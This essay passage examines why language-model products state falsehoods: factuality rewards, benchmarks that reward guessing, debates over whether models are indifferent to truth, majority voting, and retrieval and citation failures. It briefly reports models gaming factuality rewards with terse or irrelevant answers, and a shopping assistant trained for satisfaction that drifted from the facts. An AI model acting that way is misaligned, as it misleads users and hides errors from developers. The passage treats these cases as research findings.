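Unlike trivia questions, open-ended requests such as writing a biography have no answer key. Chen, Asai and colleagues compared three rewards for training the model Qwen3-8B on such requests. The first was another model's rating of the response's overall quality, from 0 to 10. The second was the share of the response's claims that documents from the web supported. The third, their own, was 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between the response and the documents, and 0 otherwise. A response of "I don't know" also earned 1.

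| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Helpfulness (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradiction found | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The quality rating did little to improve accuracy. In one example, correcting a factual error in a response raised its rating by only 0.1. Rewarding the model for the share of its claims that were supported reduced errors but made it less helpful, because it drifted towards vague, trivially true statements.

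With the all-or-nothing reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the removed claims were false or unsupported. On short questions about less familiar subjects, the model abstained 55.2% of the time, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers told it to answer every question, its accuracy was almost the same as before training (20.6% against 20.2%), so training had changed which answers it gave while adding almost no knowledge.

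This reward was open to abuse too. When *β* was too small, the model learned to write very short responses, which contain few errors because they contain little of anything. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, met a stranger case. Asked who Leon Wildes was, their model said that he was an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law. They responded with a reward in three parts:

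$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\ln(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third, which another model judges, rewards relevance and general quality. The weights *λ* and *μ* set the balance. On six test sets, the share of false claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, while responses contained 23% more correct facts and were no less helpful.

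The same researchers found that two models trained to reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, made false claims 10 and 13 percentage points more often than comparable models without that training. They suspect this is because the reinforcement learning concentrated on mathematics and code. If so, rewarding a model on some tasks can make it more truthful on those tasks but less truthful on others.

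### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between finished models and between training methods. Most benchmarks count only right answers, so Kalai and colleagues argue that choosing this way favours guessing. They prove that on such a test, as with the guessed birthday, some guess always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The training experiments above used the same rule as a reward, which reduced Llama's abstention rate to almost zero.

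On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Subtracting a point for each error reverses the order, giving o4-mini −56.2 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. The gap in accuracy didn't come from a difference in knowledge. When the question stated that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini guessed far more often and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

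Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks to find out how common such scoring is. The benchmarks came mostly from two leaderboards and included tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. Only WildBench, which uses models to grade replies to real users, gave any credit for "I don't know", and that credit was small. Such a reply can still score lower than a false one, because WildBench's instructions give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations.

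The proof is sound for a test scored this way, but it is still unknown how much of the hallucination in current models comes from such scoring. Developers don't have to choose models by accuracy alone. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, and Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

The third premise is false as a general claim. With a suitable reward, later training makes a model more likely to assert what it has learned and to decline to answer when it hasn't learned the answer. But the premise describes some training well, including the shopping assistant's, which made the model less sensitive to the facts. Developers choose the reward, but they are limited by what their graders can check. Sums and trivia are easy to check. Checking a biography takes a search and a second model, which can itself be wrong.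 If nobody has published a person's birthday, a grader can reward "I don't know" but can't check whether a date is right.

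## Whether a model's properties carry over to the whole system

A developer who can't train a fault out of a model may still be able to build a product without that fault. But according to the fourth premise of the argument from training, a product inherits its model's insensitivity to truth. This is an inference from a part to a whole, and such inferences work only for some properties.

### Composition and division

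The fallacy of composition is to conclude that a whole has a property just because its parts have it. The fallacy of division is the reverse, inferring that the parts have a property just because the whole does. *The fallacies of composition and division*, by van Eemeren and Grootendorst, illustrates both with a chair. If all its parts are wooden, the chair is wooden. But if all its parts are cheap, the chair may still be expensive, as a famous designer's chair often is. Division can fail too, because a heavy chair can have a light lining.

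They argue that a property carries over only if it meets two conditions. It must be absolute, meaning we can establish it without comparing the thing to others of its kind. "Light" fails this condition because a light machine can weigh far more than a heavy bolt. The property must also not depend on how the parts fit together. Sodium and chlorine are both poisonous, but table salt, which is made of them, is not.

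Mass carries over from an aircraft's parts to the whole. The masses of the parts add up, so the aircraft can't have less mass than its engine. The inability to fly doesn't carry over, because the aircraft can fly even though no wing, engine or seat can fly by itself.

Whether a product is sensitive to truth depends on how its parts are connected. Suppose its search component finds the page with the little-known botanist's birthday. If the software passes the page to the model, the reply can depend on the date. If the software drops the page, the reply can't, even though the product has the same parts. So we can't infer that a product is insensitive to truth just because its model is.

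The fourth premise is true for some products, even though the argument for it is bad. If a product is only a model and a loop that draws tokens from it, every reply comes from the model, so the product's error rate is the model's. ChatGPT was close to this when OpenAI released it in 2022. For products with more parts, a critic has to argue separately that each property carries over.

People can also commit the fallacy of division by assuming that a model has the same properties as the product built from it. If a product with a calculator gets 1241 × 123 right, its model may still be unable to multiply, and a developer who uses the same model without the calculator may get wrong answers. Similarly, if a product gives the wrong birthday for someone, the model may not be at fault, because the search component may have supplied a page about someone else.

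### Indifference to truth

Many critics say that language models are indifferent to truth. The best-known version of this charge uses the notion of bullshit from a 1986 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt argued that a liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. A politician who praises a town's people for making it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they did, is bullshitting in this sense. Frankfurt considered bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying.

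In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that everything ChatGPT produces is bullshit, including its true statements. They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what he or she is up to, and "soft" if not.

Hicks and his co-authors argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they reflect its design, which is to produce text that sounds human and convincing. In both cases it is indifferent to truth, and unlike a rock, which is also indifferent, it produces text that people take as assertions. They are more tentative about hard bullshit. A program built to imitate human speech has the function of seeming like a person with something to say, and they suggest that this function might count as an intention to mislead.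 They acknowledge that this step relies on controversial views about minds.

They also considered whether connecting ChatGPT to a database or search engine would help. They argued that the model writes its database queries the same way it writes everything else, and uses the results to make its text more convincing, without trying to convey the information in them. As evidence, they cited tests in which ChatGPT was connected to Wolfram Alpha, a program that does calculations, and still made mistakes, partly because it sent queries that Wolfram Alpha couldn't use.

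The model's indifference, in the sense Hicks and his co-authors mean, probably carries over to the product, since adding a search engine to a program doesn't make it care about anything. But something that doesn't care about anything can still respond to facts, as a thermometer responds to the temperature. Hicks and his co-authors also acknowledge that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance. Their argument therefore leaves open how often the product is wrong and whether its answers depend on the facts.

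Their reply about databases is evidence that the connection can fail, but an unreliable connection can still make the product much more accurate. Suppose a database has the right birthday for 99% of people, and the model fails to copy the date correctly 5% of the time. The product then gives the right date at least 94% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a model that guesses. When the model is given a page that states a date of birth, that date is usually the most convincing continuation.

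In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) argues that chatbots aren't bullshitting even by Frankfurt's definition. A bullshitter must have an ulterior motive as well as being indifferent to truth, and Routledge thinks chatbots have no such motive. An actor rehearsing a script, for example, is indifferent to whether the lines are true but isn't bullshitting. Routledge adds that chatbots can track truth indirectly, as a compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find geographic north. After "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most probable next word also makes the sentence true. In *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, Tigard (2025) agrees that recent writers have been too quick to conclude that language models are bullshitting.

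The compass comparison also applies to systems. In most places the needle points a few degrees away from true north, and navigators correct for this with a chart of the local difference. The chart doesn't change the needle, but using both gives a better bearing than the compass alone, because the chart contains information that the needle can't respond to.

Routledge's claim about motives is less secure. Liang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant for customer satisfaction rather than truth, and afterwards its claims depended much less on the product data. The assistant may have had no motive in the ordinary sense, but for the customer the result is about as bad as dealing with a salesperson who has an ulterior motive.

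### Belief and the system around the model

Shanahan asks when it is appropriate to say that something has beliefs. He considers it a category mistake to say that a bare model has them. He has no objection to the idea that a whole system could have beliefs, though he thinks a simple chatbot has none. His main condition is that the system can update its beliefs using evidence from the world.

In his 2024 note, Shanahan illustrates the condition with a pot of water. A person asked whether the pot is full can go and look before answering, but a chatbot that only exchanges text can't. He describes a series of systems that come closer to meeting the condition, starting with chatbots, followed by models that also take images, systems that can fetch web pages or run code, and finally robots. At each stage the word "belief" needs fewer caveats. Shanahan presents this as a view about how people should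 use the word, and says he is not making a metaphysical claim about what such systems are.

Adding a camera to a language model isn't enough to justify saying that the system has beliefs. Shanahan points out that a model that labels a picture "dog" may be responding to a kennel, because kennels and dogs often appear together in its training data. He would be more comfortable speaking of beliefs if a system proposed descriptions of an image, checked them (perhaps by asking a person), and trained its model to stop producing the false ones.

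One of his examples clearly shows a system responding to a fact when its language model does not. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, uses a language model to rate how useful various actions would be for carrying out an instruction, such as cleaning up a spill. The model receives no information about what is in the room. A separate component uses the robot's sensors to rate how feasible each action is, and the robot chooses the action with the best combined rating.

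Suppose the model rates the usefulness of picking up a sponge at 0.8 and a cloth at 0.2, and the robot multiplies each rating by the action's feasibility. If both objects are within reach and have a feasibility of 0.9, the sponge scores 0.72 and the cloth 0.18, so the robot takes the sponge. If there is no sponge, the model's ratings stay the same, but the sponge's feasibility drops to, say, 0.05 and its score to 0.04, so the robot takes the cloth.

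Shanahan makes a similar point about logic. People can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules, because each step preserves truth. A language model that writes out an argument offers no such guarantee, since it may only be imitating the form of valid arguments. But developers can embed the model in an algorithm that follows the rules. The system's reasoning can then be trustworthy even if the model's own reasoning is not.

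A product doesn't need beliefs to be truthful. A program that looks up a birthday and copies it might have no beliefs by Shanahan's standard and still be right nearly every time. The part of his account that counts against the fourth premise is that evidence can enter a system through components other than the model and change what the system does.

### Judging the procedure or the output

The philosopher Sarah Fisher thinks it is broadly right to compare language models with bullshitters, but she objects that a machine without intentions isn't a speaker. The wind's "shh" sound, for example, isn't a request for silence. She therefore proposes a definition that doesn't mention attitudes. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it answers a factual question with a claim it hasn't assessed for truth.

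By this definition, a model that only predicts the next token is bullshitting even when it correctly names Paris as the capital of France. A product that checks its draft against outside sources is not bullshitting, and neither is one that takes its answer from a database, even if the answer is false. Fisher compares this to a person who honestly repeats a false belief. Bullshitting depends on the whole procedure from question to reply. Adding one component can end it, so it doesn't carry over from the model to the product.

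Fisher supports her view with two replies from ChatGPT. In October 2023, she asked it to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It described a garden party in 1992, laughing onlookers and a soaked but smiling Major. In November, it replied to the same question that there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers. But further training that rewards a model for rejecting false assumptions could produce the same change without any checking.

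Her definition concerns whether a system assesses truth, however badly, and she says explicitly that its sources need not be good. A product that checked every birthday against a forged register would no longer be bullshitting, even though its answers would be wrong. By the same definition, a model that answered 99.9% of questions correctly from memory would be bullshitting every time. Her argument refutes the claim that a product must be indifferent to truth because its model is, but it gives no reason to expect the product to be accurate.

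It is also unclear what counts as assessing a statement. Ravfogel and colleagues studied small networks that compared a statement with a learned fact before predicting what came next. If that comparison counts as an assessment, then even some models on their own are not always bullshitting.

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan argued in 2025 for judging the outputs themselves, for three reasons that Wyatt sets out in *Output first*. First, models that developers have fine-tuned for correctness seem to track truth to some extent, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Second, comparing a model with a human bullshitter treats it too much like a person, because even a careless human can care about truth. Third, a definition of bullshit should be selective, but Hicks and his co-authors have to count every output as bullshit.

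Wyatt illustrates selectivity with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on a topic in philosophy, none of which exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and identifies real flaws that the author had missed. Wyatt considers only the list bullshit. He defines bullshit as an assertion that someone or something offers as a contribution to an inquiry but doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. He grants that Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons are not decisive, since a more sophisticated process-based account might avoid their objections.

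Wyatt also describes an example by Florian Cova in which tracking the truth is not enough. A waiter in an expensive French restaurant describes sardines in oil to a tourist as the "Prince of the Seas" in a sauce of Provençal fruits. The description depends on what is in the dish, and an experienced diner might work it out, but the tourist learns nothing useful. A product can fail its users in the same way if its replies depend on the facts but obscure them.

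If bullshit is a matter of outputs, the fourth premise can't establish in advance whether a product produces it, and someone has to examine the product's answers. But Wyatt's standard is lenient, because he counts a process as bullshitting only if it produces bullshit more often than not. A product that gave useless answers 40% of the time would pass. Looking only at outputs also can't distinguish a working clock from a stopped one that happens to show the right time when someone checks it.

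### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The fourth premise doesn't necessarily hold for error rates either, because a product that uses an unreliable model can still be reliable. In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann published a method for building reliable machines from parts that fail at random.

The simplest version uses three copies of a component and a voting part that outputs whatever at least two of them output. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability *η*, independently of the others, and the voting part reverses its result with probability *ε*. The probability of a wrong output is then

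$$\eta'=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2-2\eta^3)$$

If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and the voting part never fails, the output is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the voting part fails 1% of the time, the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. More copies and more rounds of voting can lower this to about 1.03%, but never below 1%, because the last voting part still fails 1% of the time. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying each signal on a bundle of wires and reading it from the majority of them, so that no single part decided the result. If the parts fail rarely enough and independently, a large enough bundle can make the error rate as low as needed.

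The Marquis de Condorcet had used similar reasoning about juries in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of jurors vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom nk p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

As the jury grows, this probability approaches 1 if *p* is more than one half and 0 if *p* is less than one half. The table gives the majority's error rate for different components and numbers of votes.

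| Error rate of each component | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 15 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, independent | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.003% |
| 10%, half of it common to all | 10% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 40%, independent | 40% | 35% | 32% | 21% |
| 60%, independent | 60% | 65% | 68% | 79% |

In the second row, half of each component's errors have a common cause, such as a misprint that all the models learned. All of them are wrong together on 5% of questions. On the other 95%, each errs independently with probability *q* = 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, so its total error rate is still 10%. With three votes, the majority's error rate is

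$$0.05+0.95\,(3q^2-2q^3)\approx 0.05+0.008\approx 5.8\%$$

This is about twice the rate for independent errors. More votes hardly help, because no number of them can bring the rate below 5%.

The last row describes questions on which most models repeat a popular mistake, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" Voting makes the answers to these questions worse, even if the models are right on most others. The two-answer assumption is often too pessimistic, though. If a question has many wrong answers and the models' mistakes are scattered among them, the right answer can win with well under half the votes.

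Voting among a model's repeated answers greatly improves accuracy if the model errs at random on 10% of attempts, but doesn't help if it always gets the same 10% of questions wrong. Both kinds of model have a 10% error rate on an ordinary test, so a developer has to repeat the questions to tell them apart.

### Errors over many steps

A system can also be much less reliable than its parts. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the failures are independent, all 100 steps succeed with probability

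$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

To complete the task 99% of the time, the system would need each step to succeed about 99.99% of the time.

Voting at every step can make up for this. With three independent attempts at each step, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the whole task succeeds 97% of the time. But if all three attempts share half of the errors at each step, the task succeeds only 60% of the time.

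The 37% figure depends on the assumptions that one failure ruins the task and that failures at different steps are independent. A later step may catch an earlier mistake. Failures may also occur together, for example because some tasks are harder at every step. If every step failed on the same 1% of tasks, the system would complete the other 99%. Correlation between steps therefore makes a long task more likely to succeed, unlike correlation between voters, which makes voting less useful.

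In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested voting on a very long task with a system named MAKER. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER handled each move separately, calling a language model repeatedly until one answer was a fixed number of votes ahead of the others. It also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong. It completed the puzzle without an error.

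A short calculation explains how this is possible. If the model gives the right move with probability *p*, and an answer needs a lead of *k* votes to win, the right move wins with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

Suppose the model is right on 99.8% of steps. Without voting, it would make about 2,100 errors over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers the probability of an error at any one step to about 8 in a billion, and the whole solution is then correct about 99.2% of the time. This again assumes that repeated answers to the same question are independent.

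MAKER is strong evidence against the claim that a product can't be more reliable than its model. But if the model had strongly preferred a wrong move at even one step, voting would probably have confirmed the mistake. The puzzle was also unusually well suited to the method. The instructions included the strategy for solving it, every step had one right answer, and the model received all the information it needed to find that answer. Most factual questions that people ask a chatbot lack at least one of these features.

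### How independent language models are

Using several different models does not guarantee independent errors, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

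Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, as did models of similar size or with the same underlying design. But choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public information linking the two. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

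Part of this agreement may come from the tests. Multiple-choice questions often include one especially tempting wrong answer, so people who got them wrong would probably also agree more often than chance. If the answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will be marked wrong together for giving the same right answer. The agreement rate also doesn't measure how often two models both get a question wrong, which affects voting too. A tempting wrong answer is still a problem for a product that relies on voting, whatever makes it tempting.

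*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. By comparison, a majority vote among 15 independent models, each right only 75% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time on questions with two options.

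At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer them. That is weak evidence, because if the questions had four options, 15 random guesses would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The paper also says that no method of combining the answers without an answer key could recover that knowledge. The result for majority voting doesn't establish this, because a method that gave more weight to the better models might do better. But a product can't use such a method unless there is a way to tell which models are better on each question.

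Forecasts provide another measure of independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall exactly together. If *n* forecasters have errors of the same typical size, an average error of zero and a correlation of *r* between each pair, averaging their forecasts is only as useful as averaging

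$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this comes to about 1.2. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 2.1.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the questions may not have been comparable. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it too low a probability. The models' 0.77 therefore includes shared bad luck as well as shared mistakes.

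A second model can still be useful. On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave different answers 40% of the time, and a product could treat each disagreement as a warning. Agreement is a less reliable signal. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

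Voting cannot supply a fact that none of the models has. If the botanist's birthday was not in the training data of any of three models, the product can at best use their disagreement as a reason to answer "I don't know". To give the right date, it needs evidence from outside the models, such as the university's page, and a model that uses that evidence correctly.

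## When retrieval makes outputs depend on good sources

Retrieval can make a reply about the little-known botanist's birthday depend on the university's page, but only if several steps succeed. Researchers have measured how often those steps fail.

### From a question to a cited answer

The technique's usual abbreviation, RAG, comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The system it describes searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turned each passage into a list of numbers, and a second did the same for each question. The system ranked passages by how well their lists matched the question's. It then joined each of the top five or ten passages to the question and gave the combined text to a language model, which wrote the answer.

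If *x* is the question, *z* a passage and *y* an answer, and *q*(*x*) and *d*(*z*) are the lists of numbers for the question and the passage, then

$$p(z\mid x)\propto e^{\,d(z)\cdot q(x)},\qquad p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top }k}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

The first formula gives each passage a weight, and the second uses those weights to average the probabilities the model gives an answer after each passage. Suppose the search gives the university's page a weight of 0.8 and gives 0.2 to a page about someone else with the same name. If the model gives "12 October" a probability of 0.95 after the university's page and 0.01 after the other, the weighted average is about 0.76.

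On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the retrieval system gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time. A model with 11 billion parameters that answered from memory scored 34.5%, although the retrieval system's language model had only 400 million. Many later products skip the averaging. They put the retrieved documents into the model's input with the question, and the model adds citations to its answer.

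The research agents of 2025 and 2026 write a query, read the results, look for gaps and search again before producing a long report (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, 2026). Hirsch, Wan and colleagues examined three such open-source systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026). Each system divides the work among a searcher that condenses web pages, a researcher that turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator that directs the others and assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, because each rewriting can corrupt a fact or lose its citation.

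### Four conditions and a worked example

For an answer to depend on a good source, and for a reader to be able to confirm it, four conditions must hold:

1. The collection contains the truth.
2. The search finds it.
3. The model follows it over its own memory.
4. The cited page supports the sentence that cites it.

Suppose the collection contains the truth for 95% of questions, the search finds it in 90% of those cases, and the model follows it in 95% of the cases where the search succeeds. The system then answers from the right passage on

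$$0.95\times0.90\times0.95\approx 81\%$$

of questions. Multiplying is legitimate even if the failures are related, because each percentage covers only the questions that survived the previous step.

If the system guesses on the remaining 19% of questions and is wrong 70% of the time, about 13% of all its answers are false. If it abstains on those questions instead, almost none of its answers are false, but it answers only 81% of the questions. The guesses could easily be wrong more than 70% of the time, since the 2020 system was right only 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

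However, it is difficult for a system to abstain on exactly the right questions. It may detect that a search has found nothing useful, but it is less likely to detect that it has ignored or misread a good passage. If it abstains only when the search fails, it answers 85.5% of questions and still gets about 3% of all questions wrong, so 3.5% of its answers are wrong.

Whether the citation supports the sentence affects how many answers a reader can check, but it doesn't enter the calculation, because an answer can be right even if its citation is useless. If the cited page supports 70% of the answers that came from the right passage, readers can confirm the answers to only 57% of questions.

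### Finding the right document in legal research

Legal research is a demanding test of the search, because the vendors already own large collections of statutes and court decisions. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's parent company, claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims on three products between March and May 2024. The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions, registered them publicly before the test and marked the responses by hand.

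They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if it declined to answer or gave correct information without citing a source. They also compared each hallucinated response with the documents the product had retrieved, to work out what had probably gone wrong. The last three columns give shares of the hallucinated responses, and a single response can have several causes.

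| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor search | Inapplicable source | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 20% | 23% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 34% | 34% | 49% |

When Lexis+ AI made errors, it was most often because it failed to find the right document. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. Westlaw's product more often found useful documents but misread them. It cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court decided. A better search engine would have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw's product.

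Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, so it often couldn't give a complete answer. Its complete answers were still unreliable. About 45% of them were hallucinated, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI. Inapplicable sources are a particular problem in law because legal collections keep decisions that later courts have overruled, and a search based on similar wording can't reliably distinguish these from decisions that still stand.

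All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. The questions were deliberately hard, so the percentages don't estimate how often lawyers met errors in ordinary use. The results are also out of date, and LexisNexis released a new version of its product soon after the test. More recent evidence is limited. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* reports that in April 2026 a court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, but one brief doesn't establish an error rate.

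Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three other legal products and ChatGPT on 200 questions from law firms, though it later dropped one question. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. These scores can't show improvement since 2024, because the questions were different and often specified which jurisdiction's law to search. None of the products from the earlier study took part, and vendors could withdraw before publication. The legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for citing valid authorities. When ChatGPT couldn't find a particular judgment or law, it reported this and then answered from its training, which sometimes earned it partial credit.

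### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

Retrieving the right page doesn't help if the model still answers from what it learned in training. In research from 2021, models ignored a contradicting passage about 47% of the time. Current models usually follow the passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and put one false sentence before each question, such as one naming the wrong director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

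In another version, the models first answered from memory, then received the false sentence as a new source that contradicted their answer. The figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and the models were less likely to change their answers about well-known facts. Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false claim on 84.6% of the most obscure questions but only 53.8% of the best-known ones. A product that drafts an answer before it searches may therefore rely less on what it finds.

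Whether a model should give way depends on which source is more reliable. Suppose the passage is right with probability *a* and the model's memory with probability *m*, independently, and the two never make the same mistake. When they disagree, the probability that the passage is right is

$$\frac{a(1-m)}{1-am}$$

If a passage is right 95% of the time, whether the model should follow it depends on how likely the model is to be right without it. For the botanist's birthday, where the model's chance of being right, *m*, is about 1/365, the passage is right in 95% of disagreements, so the model should follow it. For a fact that the model gets right 99.9% of the time, the passage is right in only about 2% of disagreements, so the model should suspect it. But when Jeripity Venkata simply put the false sentence before the question, four of the five models followed it almost as often for famous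 facts as for obscure ones.

How believable the passage sounds also matters. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) established a model's beliefs, then showed it passages that contradicted them. If the belief was that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party. When GPT-5.2 was told to answer multiple-choice questions using only the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with implausible contradictions than with passages that matched its beliefs.

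The opposite instruction also failed. When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. So a model can accept a false page because it sounds right. Rejecting implausible claims is useful when they are absurd, but it can also lead a model to reject true news that is surprising.

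### Whether the cited page supports the sentence

A cited source may not exist, may not support the claim, or may be unsuitable for the reader's purpose, as *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out in discussing health information. Current research agents mostly cite sources that exist. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write reports on 130 research questions, fetched the cited pages and used another model to compare each claim with its source. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the share of these models' claims that the cited pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

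When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links worked as well as before. The researchers suggest that the models mixed up facts from the many pages they had read.

Their method probably understates support somewhat, because the grader failed any claim it was uncertain about and the software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Audits using other methods produce very different figures. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports one in which only about 11% of 98,020 claims lacked sufficient support. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across search engines and research agents. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's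 AI Overviews on medical questions, estimated it at 57%, with a margin of error of more than ten points either way. The exact rate is uncertain, but judging by most of these audits, a reader who trusts a citation without opening it will often be misled about what the source contains.

An unsupported claim can still be true. For the New York Times, the start-up Oumi checked Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, on 4,326 searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. Google objected that the study had "serious holes".

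*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that uses retrieval. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and attach a source that looks relevant.

Citations also get lost or corrupted as text passes between components. Hirsch and colleagues took sentences from 20 research tasks and compared each with the material given to the component that wrote it. Components that summarised a single document made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the component that summarised all the results of a search at once made mistakes in 62%. The most common mistake among AI-Q's components below the orchestrator was stating things that their material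 didn't support. The study's automatic grader agreed with human judges on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so small differences between components are unreliable.

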